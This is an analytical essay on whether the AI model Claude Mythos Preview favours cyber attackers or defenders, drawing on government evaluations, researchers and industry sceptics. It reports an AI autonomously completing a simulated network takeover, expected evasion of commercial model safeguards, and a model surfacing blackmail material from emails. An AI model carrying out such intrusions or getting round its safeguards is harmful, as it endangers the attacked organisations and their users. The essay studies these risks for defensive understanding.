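AI might reduce some of the other costs too. In a 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of the items it flagged were real passwords. A language model found more than 600, with over 95 percent correct. Without human help, a model also discovered that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Searching the emails with even the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, but the researchers expected prices to keep falling.

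They also argued that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the income.

By May 2026 this argument had reached the general press. An analysis on the website of the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, *How Claude's Mythos AI model may cause security issues for your money*, described crime as becoming "less constrained by human labour and more constrained by access to computing power". The Australian Signals Directorate drew the same conclusion from AISI's finding that Mythos kept improving with more computing power throughout the range tested. The agency added that running such a model might still be too expensive for most individuals.

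### Three kinds of attacker

Unskilled criminals, organised gangs and states would gain in different ways. The UK NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* distinguished between similar groups in January 2024. The NCSC expected AI to help novices most with tricking people, for instance with convincing fake emails, and expected writing exploits to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. That forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, but people who were alarmed in 2026 thought there had been one, at least in hacking.

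Unskilled criminals would gain an ability they never had. This is the most frightening case because there are many of them, and some want to cause damage rather than make money. But they would still need to choose a target, avoid detection and, if they wanted money, collect it. Many could already rent tools from more capable criminals.

Ransomware gangs already know how to lock or steal an organisation's files and demand payment, but they don't have enough skilled people to attack everyone who might pay. The labour-cost argument therefore applies best to them, and they seem likely to gain the most in the short run. In 2025 the UK NCSC thought skilled criminals would probably also get around the safeguards on commercial models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help the novices too.

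States do not need an attack to pay for itself. The strongest states already employ excellent hackers, so Carlini and colleagues thought in 2025 that the models of the time would do little for them. A model like Mythos could still let these states run more operations at once and find more zero-days to keep for later. Less capable states would gain more, because they could do what once required an agency with hundreds of specialists. Anthropic named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of past state-sponsored attacks and warned that AI could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies".

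### How long the danger would last

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expected the danger to last only through a "transitional period". They compared Mythos with fuzzers, the random-input tools that had missed the FFmpeg flaw. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers find flaws. They did, but they later became an essential tool for defenders. The researchers thought attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies released their models carelessly.

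They did not say how long the transition would last. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's systems "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. Many attacks could therefore happen even if the danger was temporary. In the think-tank report *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) was more pessimistic, expecting a lasting rise in the general level of risk and only partial, uneven stabilisation as defenders adopted AI.

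Researchers can test the claims about finding and exploiting flaws directly. In Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit* (2026), a record of a press briefing on 13 May, the German computer scientist Thorsten Holz said his team had worked with two American universities and with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a benchmark for how well models exploit flaws in a controlled environment. An experiment could also compare untrained people who have such a model with untrained people who don't. Researchers can check the claims about the speed of patching and the arrival of rival models against records.

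It is harder to test whether successful attacks rise as a result. Victims often keep quiet, criminals seldom reveal their tools, and attacks can increase for other reasons. Chmura did give time frames for her forecasts. On 28 April she wrote that there was a realistic possibility of no immediate surge in large AI-driven attacks, because access was still restricted. Three to 12 months out, she thought it likely that non-state groups would take a greater part in sophisticated operations. She called more exploitation of N-days in that period only "a realistic possibility", so a year without an increase would barely count against that forecast.

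## The case that the alarm was overstated

Many people who work in software security never shared the alarm. A Reuters analysis, published by Insurance Journal on 20 May as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), reported their reasons. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called Mythos Preview a real technical advance, but thought the response was not justified by what was known about how its abilities would carry over to real attacks.

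Evans accepted that the model was better but doubted that attacks would follow. Other sceptics doubted that it was much better. Tests can settle how much better the model is, but whether attacks follow depends on how criminals work and what holds them back.

If public models can do the same things as Mythos Preview, criminals already have the ability and Anthropic's restrictions protect nobody. To show that the alarm was overstated, a sceptic therefore also has to point out that no disaster has followed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people made this argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though it found Mythos Preview clearly ahead at writing exploits.

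### More flaws than anyone could fix

One researcher with early access to Mythos Preview told Reuters that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months, if not years. The hard part was checking the reports, deciding which mattered and fixing those without breaking anything. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, said much the same in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026): "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." If he is right, doubling the number of reports adds to that pile without increasing the number of fixes.

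Vulnerability reports can cause a lot of work, as they did for curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In November 2026 its developers received 45 reports in one email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they worked "fiercely" for days and accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why it accepted so few. Still, Stenberg was considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

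Lindner also pointed out that over 99 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched at launch. This is poor evidence that fixing is the bottleneck, because the figure mostly reflects how new the findings were. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for only six weeks, and the company gives software makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

The larger problem with the argument is that an attacker needs only one usable flaw that the owner hasn't fixed, and doesn't care whether a fix would break something else. So if defenders can't fix flaws any faster, a tool that finds more of them could help attackers most. The researcher with early access seems to have recognised this, and described organisations' inability to process so many findings as the bigger challenge such models bring.

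Better models might also ease the bottleneck a little. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, said Mythos helped experienced staff reduce false alarms and focus on the most pressing risks.

### Attacks that need no new flaw

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official who now works for the security company Halcyon, said that "our adversaries have gotten really good without AI". She told Reuters that ransomware attacks were taking less than an hour and that most threats still didn't involve AI. If she is right, these criminals are not limited by a shortage of undiscovered flaws.

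Attackers often do not need a software flaw because they can log in with a stolen password, and finding more flaws does little to stop that. In Lawyers Weekly's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), the security company dotSec cited Verizon's 2025 survey of over 22,000 incidents, in which stolen credentials were the most common way in, at 22 percent of breaches. Lindner gave the example of a hacker who impersonates an employee's boss or someone from the IT department.

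*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, made a broader version of this case. It called fears of AI-driven attacks "understandable, but misplaced", because in practice AI was making familiar methods faster, cheaper and easier to use. It said defenders who worried about AI-made zero-days while neglecting stolen passwords and fake emails risked "preparing for the wrong fight".

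Kaiser's point shows that criminals can manage without AI, but they might still gain a lot from it. A gang that can lock up a company's files in an hour may still lack the people to attack more companies, and the labour-cost argument is about that shortage. The survey that dotSec cited also found that attacks through flaws in VPNs and other devices at the edge of a network had risen eightfold in a year. Owners took a median of 32 days to patch these flaws, while the median time to exploitation was zero days. A model that writes exploits would help criminals carry out these attacks.

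CSIS itself expected AI to help mid-level groups most, since they know enough to check a model's output but have lacked the resources to work quickly and at scale. It also noted that Mythos Preview was available only to selected companies, and that the gap between the laboratory and what attackers use remained significant "for now". This gap was a good reason not to panic in May, but only until criminals had comparable models.

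### Computing power, a harness and expertise

Even an attacker with access to Mythos Preview might not get much out of it. Grieco compared an unprepared organisation to someone who has only ever ridden a bike and is given a Formula One car, who might get it to go straight but won't set a fast lap. He said getting the most from the model took computing power and a rigorous harness.

A harness lets the model test an idea repeatedly until it works. According to the security training organisation SANS, most cybersecurity experiments with Mythos have used a harness, and the model alone is less impressive than the workflow around it.

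AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing participants, 100 million tokens cost between $2,500, if all are input, and $12,500, if all are output. If every attempt used its full allowance, each successful takeover would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000 in computing, probably nearer the lower figure because a model working this way reads far more than it writes. AISI estimated that the same attack would take a human 20 hours, which might well be cheaper.

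These costs can fall quickly. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With the same allowance and prices, this would halve the cost of each success. On a panel at Vanderbilt University, Nick Adam of the financial company State Street also called the computing and harness requirements a barrier to entry, but one that "will be solved pretty quickly".

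Attackers also need expertise. CSIS found that malware written with AI often contains serious errors, and that less skilled criminals frequently can't recognise them. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, share the same encryption flaws, which came from templates generated by the AI tool WormGPT. Carlini and colleagues had argued in 2025 that a model's mistakes do criminals little harm. That is true of mistakes in an exploit, which an attacker can test, but less true of mistakes the attacker never notices.

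In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie (2026) added that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source programs. They expected Mythos Preview, out of the box, to be weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and the custom software of regional banks. But they thought an attacker who knew one of these fields well could make up for the weakness, and might then find flaws that Anthropic's engineers lacked the knowledge to look for.

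The need for expertise is hard to rely on as a safeguard because Mythos Preview reduces it. The researcher who complained of too many bugs also told Reuters that the model could find more "with a weaker prompt" than its predecessors, which had needed longer and more complicated instructions. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, told IT Brew that people with more expertise could already get the same results from other models, and that these abilities would eventually become more automated and more widely available. Goldstein and others who were alarmed had been saying something similar, though Mogull gave no date.

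If a good harness matters as much as the model, that also counts against the sceptics, because attackers can build one around a weaker model that anyone can use. Martin Riley, of the security services company Bridewell, wrote in Computer Weekly's *Mythos is turning up the heat on risk, not rewriting the rules* that security teams already used several AI models together to map targets, look for weaknesses and check what they found. He therefore thought Mythos was "less a breakthrough and more a marker of direction", but that it was getting easier for both attackers and defenders to get started.

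John Bruce of Quorum Cyber argued the opposite in the same series. In Computer Weekly's *Claude Mythos forces the conversation on defensive AI*, he wrote that the model had "suddenly and significantly" changed the rules, and that the time attackers took to exploit a flaw had fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours. But a restricted model that was only weeks old can't have caused a fall that began in 2018, so his figures fit Riley's account of a continuing trend better than his own claim of a sudden change.

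### The marketing charge

Mythos Preview brought Anthropic a great deal of attention, and the people who most distrusted the story thought Anthropic had announced it for that reason. In his first post on the launch, Schneier complained that reporters were "breathlessly repeating Anthropic's talking points". Anthropic announced the model itself, with a list of famous partners, when it could have let AISI publish its results first and approached partners quietly.

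In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, described a routine of "Scare, hype, release". He noted that several of the people behind OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 in 2019, including Dario Amodei, now worked at Anthropic. By June, when Marcus was writing, the company had started selling a Mythos model with added guardrails to anyone who would pay, and he took this as proof that the danger had never been serious. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to sell such models once it had safeguards, so whether the guardrails worked matters more than the release, which alone doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

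The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked whether Anthropic had held the model back simply because it lacked the computing capacity for a general release. The company had been suffering outages and limiting use at peak times. That explanation and everything Anthropic said about the model could both be true.

Some sceptics went further and denied that the model was a large advance. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and writer Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already claimed over 500 zero-days for the earlier Opus 4.6. On one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6, which he called "solid incremental progress". But the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent. Newport also cited two tests in which small public models found the same flaws as Mythos, but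 one of his readers pointed out that both were the same experiment by the security company AISLE, which had given the models the faulty piece of code and often a hint.

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic would not release the details and just said "trust us". It is hard to see how he could be so sure without those details.

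Few outsiders could check, and their findings differed. Stenberg had expected a long list of vulnerabilities when Mythos Preview examined curl in May, but the report listed only five as "confirmed". After several hours, his team had reduced these to one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

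But curl is an unusually hard place to find anything new. Other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg acknowledged that each round leaves fewer easy bugs for the next. His result is good evidence that Mythos Preview finds little new in code that AI has already searched thoroughly. He expected projects that had never used such tools to find huge numbers of flaws, with Mythos or with many other models, and warned that those that didn't look were leaving the flaws for attackers. Stenberg thought Anthropic had exaggerated how special its model was, but he also thought the danger from AI in general was real.

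AISI instead tested whether the model could carry out an attack, and Mythos Preview was the first to complete its 32-step simulation. AISI is a government body with no product to sell, so its result counters the charge that Anthropic invented the advance. But the result does not show that the model can break into a well-defended company. As AISI said, the simulated network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The company dotSec noted a similar limit in Anthropic's Firefox test, which left out the sandbox and other protections of an ordinary user's browser. The 181 working attacks alone would not have taken over a normal Firefox user's computer.

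Disclosure rules explain part of the secrecy. Anthropic could not responsibly describe thousands of unpatched flaws, but it could have published the model's false alarm rate without helping attackers. It did report that security contractors had largely agreed with the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198 findings. Schneier and Lie called this impressive but incomplete. They did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and took its decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness". They wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academic researchers.

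Many of the sceptics had commercial interests too. Evans and Lindner work for companies that sell software security, and in March investors had feared that AI models would damage that business. This is not a reason to dismiss their arguments, just as Anthropic's commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss AISI's results.

### The SATAN panic of 1995

Some sceptics had seen a similar alarm before. In April 1995 the security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched computer networks for weaknesses. The name, short for Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, added to the alarm. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) collected the reactions. One analyst compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Donn Parker, a veteran computer security expert, thought the internet was about to be "completely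 wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics.

People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within a few weeks, and the internet kept working. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995) asked a security mailing list in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, "Hey, are we still here??" He doubted that many hackers would use it, partly because it needed so much memory that it had crashed his machine. Bicknell (1995) replied the same day that he agreed about the hype but not about the reasons. A month later, Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true yet. dotSec later wrote that attackers did use SATAN, but that defenders also used it and got better at finding and fixing problems.

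The comparison is a useful warning against confident predictions of disaster, but the two programs differ in important ways. SATAN recognised several common problems and reported them "without actually exploiting them", according to its makers' description, *What SATAN Is* (1995). The program also explained how to correct each one. Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws, for which no fix exists, and write exploits for them.

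SATAN was also available to everyone from the first day, so the calm that followed tested the fears about it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations chosen for their good intentions, so a quiet May is little evidence of what would happen if criminals had it. Not every such alarm has been false, either. The American exploit behind WannaCry appeared online in April 2017, and within a month hospitals were turning patients away.

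Klaus's point about memory soon stopped applying because ordinary computers had enough of it, but slow repairs remained a problem. Late in 1996, well over a year after SATAN became freely available, Farmer used it to check thousands of websites and found many weaknesses that their owners had not fixed.

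## The case that defenders gain more than attackers

Some people who accept that Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious flaws think this is mostly good news. Alexander Babuta made the case at the 2026 London showcase of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the research centre he directs at the Alan Turing Institute. He said companies could use such models to find vulnerabilities in their own systems quickly and patch them, which would "strengthen digital security for everyone".

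Computer Weekly covered the event in *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, though some speakers were less hopeful than the headline. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh had a different reason for calm. He and his colleagues studied discussions on cybercrime forums for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), and in most of them, members lacked the basic skills to commit crimes effectively with AI tools. This suggests that attackers gain little, but it doesn't show that defenders gain much. The study covered only the years up to the end of 2025, before Mythos.

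Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, took a pessimistic view. He described the 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in AISI's test and said, "It was a system that hacked." He also said that nobody fully knows how to guarantee that such systems stay under meaningful human control as they grow more capable. That uncertainty is also a problem for defenders who give AI systems wide access to their own networks.

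### Why attackers have had the advantage

An attacker needs only one good flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. *The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains that this has favoured attackers because automated tools miss many flaws that a skilled person can find by reading the code. An attacker can therefore spend months looking for a single one. Browser makers never expected to stop every such attack, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for almost everyone. If a machine can cheaply find whatever a skilled person can, defenders can fix those flaws before a patient attacker finds them.

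Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos, gives a more exact version of this argument in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. An attacker's zero-days are the flaws they have found that defenders haven't. If both sides search only a little of the code, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker keeps nearly all of their zero-days, but they keep almost none if defenders search almost everything.

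But better tools for everyone could help attackers for quite a while before they help defenders. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently and equally well. If each side finds 10 percent, attackers have 100 flaws, but defenders have also found ten of those, which leaves 90 to use. If each side finds half, attackers have 250 left to use. That number doesn't fall back to 90 until each side finds 90 percent. Chauvin thinks two sides using the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders, provided they fix the flaws before anyone uses them.

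### Source code and the head start

Defenders might avoid this awkward middle period by searching first. A company has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the finished program, which is much harder to read. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier agreed that flaws are easier to find in source code, but he expected AI tools to manage without it soon. Anthropic already had evidence that they could. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs and search it for flaws. They say it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that would let an attacker crash servers remotely or take control of smartphones.

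Attackers and defenders have the same access to open-source code, so defenders have a head start there only if they have a better model, and that advantage may be small. In *The day after the zero-days* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, a developer describes reproducing one of Mythos's operating-system findings with free software and three other models, one of them open-weight. He advises defenders to assume that attackers are equally capable. Reproducing a known finding is easier than making a new one, so this is weaker evidence than he suggests. In Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the security company AISLE also says it matches Mythos at finding zero-days using widely available models. AISLE sells this service, so it has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, attackers could build the same thing.

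A head start also helps only people who can fix what they find. Google used AI to find and fix 1,072 vulnerabilities in its Chrome browser in June, more than in the previous two years together, according to 凤凰网's *AI发现了互联网隐藏多年的漏洞，修复它们的人快忙不过来了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. The same article describes Matteo Collina, who helps maintain Node.js, an open-source tool that Netflix and Uber use. Like Google, he has the source code, but Google has far more engineers. In February the project received 4.6 times its usual number of vulnerability reports, and by October Collina was working seven days a week and leaving AI agents to continue at night.

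In *Keep calm. Hack on*, a talk to Australian hackers, Feil (2026) quoted an old belief that "offense takes skill, defense takes money". AI costs money and replaces skill, so it ought to favour defence. But Feil, who runs a French company that tests security by attacking its clients, thought the gains might go mainly to organisations with money, especially those that already had skilled staff. Bank of America, for example, brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos found (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*), which a small charity running the same kind of software can't do.

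Even a rich defender can't always use AI as freely as an attacker. The UK NCSC made this point in a September post that Whitehouse (2026) quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. The NCSC also said there was much defenders could do. One likely reason for the difference is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target, whereas a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on systems that patients depend on.

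### A finite stock of flaws

The boldest optimistic claim is that the flaws will run out. "The defects are finite," Mozilla wrote in April, after fixing 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. Mozilla had not seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. It took this as a sign that better models would not keep finding strange new kinds of flaws, because people design programs like Firefox in separate parts to keep them understandable.

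Chauvin guessed that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, had found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs it examined. Nobody had ever searched most of these programs properly, and he thinks severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right piece of code. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. He made exceptions for a few subtler kinds of flaw, such as those that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

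Evidence from Linux makes Chauvin's estimate look optimistic. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduates at Arizona State University used earlier GPT models to find about 300 flaws in the core of Linux, compared with a reported 479 for Mythos. They found about 600 after organising the models' work in a similar way to Mythos's. When they also trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, they found about 1,000, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. If the counts are comparable, Mythos had found less than half of the flaws there. But these totals weren't limited to severe flaws, as Chauvin's estimate was.

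Even if "Zero is finally possible", as AISLE advertises, it would be hard to know when a program had no vulnerabilities left, because a search that finds none may only have reached the limit of one method. In September, for example, AISLE researcher Stanislav Fort reported six vulnerabilities in curl, the data-transfer program, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE's *Accelerating to Zero* links to the report and says curl's maintainers patched all six.

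The stock of flaws also changes as programmers write new code:

flaws next year = flaws this year − flaws removed + flaws added

Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and each year its makers find and fix half of those present at the start of the year. All the numbers are invented.

| | New code adds 100 a year | New code adds 600 a year | New code contains 600 a year, but checks catch 480 before release |
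|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one year | 600 | 1,100 | 620 |
| After two years | 400 | 1,150 | 430 |
| After three years | 300 | 1,175 | 335 |
| Eventual level | 200 | 1,200 | 240 |

The number of flaws eventually settles at the number added each year divided by the share removed each year, so it never reaches zero while new code adds any. In the middle column, the makers fix 500 flaws in the first year, 550 in the second and 575 in the third, a record every year, while the program gets worse. Record numbers of fixes, such as Chrome's in June, therefore can't show on their own that software is running out of flaws. The same is true of the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026, which Hendrix and Faler report had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025.

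AI may also add more flaws to software, because it lets people write far more code. Schneier wrote in April that programs AI makes on demand were "generally filled with vulnerabilities", partly because the people asking for them don't understand security. But he thought the models were improving, and that a program made for one user and soon deleted would be hard to attack because outsiders would never see its code. Mozilla acknowledged in a footnote that if AI makes programs too complicated for people to understand, flaws could multiply faster than anyone can find them.

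### Checking code before release

The right-hand column of the table depends on catching flaws before the software is released. This is the best argument for the defenders, because it also avoids the problem of slow patching. If a programmer removes a flaw before release, no owner has to install a fix. Chauvin points out that Project Glasswing mostly found old flaws in software already in use, so its early results did not have this advantage.

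Google already checks new code this way. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two automatic systems that look for flaws in new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. One is a fuzzer, which runs constantly and usually picks up a change within hours. The other, BigSleep, uses a language model to review changes once a day. From April to September 2026, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities that developers fixed and BigSleep found 45. Only about a quarter of the flaws overlapped, though experiments with flaws reported since 2023 suggested the true overlap was nearer 60 percent.

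These figures support the optimists' case because AI quickly caught new flaws that a specialised fuzzer had missed. They also show that skilled programmers still added dozens of vulnerabilities in six months to one of the world's most heavily tested pieces of software. Few software makers test their code as thoroughly as Google does, and an open-source project has less time to check a change, since anyone can read it as soon as developers publish it.

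### The precedent of fuzzing

Fuzzers are also the optimists' main historical example. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that defenders now rely on these tools, which people once feared. OSS-Fuzz, started in 2016, runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source software. Feil counts it among the tools that have made flaws in heavily checked programs harder to find and exploit.

Fuzzing is a less comforting precedent for programs that got less attention. Chauvin notes that setting up a fuzzer takes a lot of work, so OSS-Fuzz tests only a small part of the code in many critical projects. It publishes reports on what it covers, and attackers concentrate on the rest. A language model needs much less preparation, so AI could test the code that fuzzing missed.

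But a fuzzer normally only finds crashes, and a person still has to turn them into attacks. Mythos Preview can write the exploit as well. Chauvin expects this to help attackers much more than defenders. He compares roughly 4,000 vulnerabilities graded critical in 2025 with about 240 that CISA, the American cyber defence agency, added that year to its list of flaws attackers were using. He thinks the gap is mostly because attackers lacked the time to exploit more. Not every critical flaw is exploitable, so the gap overstates how much attackers could gain.

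Exploits help defenders decide what to fix first. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the FreeBSD file-server flaw because they would have expected a standard protection to stop any attack. They learned that the protection didn't cover that code only when the model tried to write an exploit.

Defenders can also make exploits harder to write. Carlini and colleagues warn that protections that only make an attack tedious will lose much of their value, because an AI model will keep working through tedious steps, but they expect hard barriers to remain useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the browser's layers of defence stopped some of the models' attempts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* is more pessimistic. Its mathematical model gives attackers a built-in advantage, though it also recommends stronger barriers.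 Nobody can measure the variables in that mathematical model directly, so it offers a reason why attackers might be ahead but doesn't show that they are.

### Systems that nobody can update

Many machines will gain nothing from a new patch. Chauvin lists devices whose makers never provided a way to update them, hardware that newer software no longer supports, and abandoned programs that many organisations still run. If a researcher publishes a flaw in one of these, attackers learn something useful and the owner may be able to do very little. The finite-stock argument doesn't help here, because nobody is fixing the flaws in these systems.

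Owners can still replace such systems, disconnect them or put a protective layer in front of them. Schneier suggests AI systems that block malicious traffic before it reaches software nobody can patch. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* reports that Chichester of the UK NCSC called the new models an opportunity and said that "Attackers aren't omnipotent", but also told organisations to deal with their legacy systems. This is sound advice, but for a water company it could mean replacing equipment meant to last for decades.

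### How long is "eventually"?

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most "eventually", but it gave no date, so a bad year wouldn't prove it wrong. The forecast is consistent with both a wave of attacks in 2027 and safer software in 2035. It also suits Anthropic commercially, because customers have a reason to buy its tool both during the danger and afterwards.

Others who work on defence are less sure that defenders will gain more. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, thought AI had become essential for finding flaws. But in ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), he wrote that he didn't know whether attackers or defenders would have the overall advantage.

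Chauvin expects a bumpy 2026 and 2027 before the search for flaws clearly favours defence. His optimism is narrower than Anthropic's, because he thinks AI that can work its way through a victim's live network strongly favours attackers and may remain a serious problem long after usable flaws have become scarce. He guesses that such AI could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

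## How large a step in hacking ability Mythos was

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from Mythos Preview depends partly on how much better it was than the models both sides already had. It was far better at turning flaws into working exploits. It was also better at finding flaws, though probably by a smaller margin, because some of the sudden rise in discoveries may have come from companies spending much more to look for them.

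### What Anthropic's search found

In Anthropic's search, Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of Mythos Preview a different file so that the copies wouldn't report the same flaw hundreds of times. Before Anthropic told a software maker about a flaw, professional contractors checked the report by hand.

The researchers looked mainly for mistakes in how programs handle memory, partly because software can confirm them. One such tool, AddressSanitizer, checks a program as it runs and reports an error when the program touches memory it shouldn't. If the model's sample input triggers that error, the flaw is real. This partly answers Schneier's complaint that outsiders didn't know the model's false alarm rate, but only for memory flaws. No tool can so easily confirm a flaw such as a website showing one customer another customer's bills, because whether that is a flaw depends on what the programmer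 intended.

The contractors also graded how serious the flaws were. Their grade matched the model's in 89 percent of 198 reports and was within one grade of it in 98 percent. But Anthropic had sent them the reports it already thought most severe, so these figures may not hold for the thousands of others.

The OpenBSD flaw is a good example of what people had missed for decades. Computers number the data they send each other, and the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD's code subtracted one number from another to decide which came first, which works only if they are less than half the range apart, as they always are in legitimate traffic. The code also failed to check the start of a reported stretch of data, but this was normally harmless because a start that was slightly too early made no difference. Only the combination of the two flaws let a stranger crash the machine.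 A reviewer looking at either piece of code alone would have had little reason to worry, and a fuzzer would have had to hit on the right combination by chance.

The flaw had gone unnoticed since 1998, but that doesn't show that only Mythos Preview could have found it.

### The same flaws, shown to cheap models

Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE tested whether other models could find the same flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes isolating the faulty FreeBSD code, explaining where it fitted into the system and showing it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens, while Mythos Preview cost Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens.

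The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of reasoning and suggested nearly the same fix OpenBSD's developers had made. Others worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had graded the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

Many sceptics cited this experiment, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview, which had to pick the relevant code out of an entire operating system. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show open models could find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

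A reader then gave one of the small models the patched FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each. All six found the flaw in the unpatched code every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b correctly reported every time that the patched code was safe. Three of the six raised a false alarm on every attempt. False alarms matter a lot in practice because someone has to check them. A model that flags all 10,000 functions in a program will include its ten real flaws, along with 9,990 false alarms.

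AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, is better evidence for the sceptics. It describes small models scanning whole codebases without being told where to look. They repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In OpenBSD, AISLE had found only candidate bugs at that point. So it seems a cheap model with a good harness could already find fairly straightforward flaws, even old ones in important software. The evidence is weaker for flaws as subtle as the one in OpenBSD.

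### Better at searching, or just searching more?

XBOW, a company that tests security by attacking its clients' systems, had ten experts compare Mythos Preview with other models. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could also read the source code. It found about 11 flaws for every one it missed (about 92 percent of the total), compared with roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5 (about 88 percent).

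Mythos Preview did best on the hardest code. It found real flaws in a protective layer of Chrome's JavaScript engine, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. It did worse on tasks that needed practical judgement. It was also expensive, and XBOW often got equal or better results for less money by giving GPT-5.5 more time.

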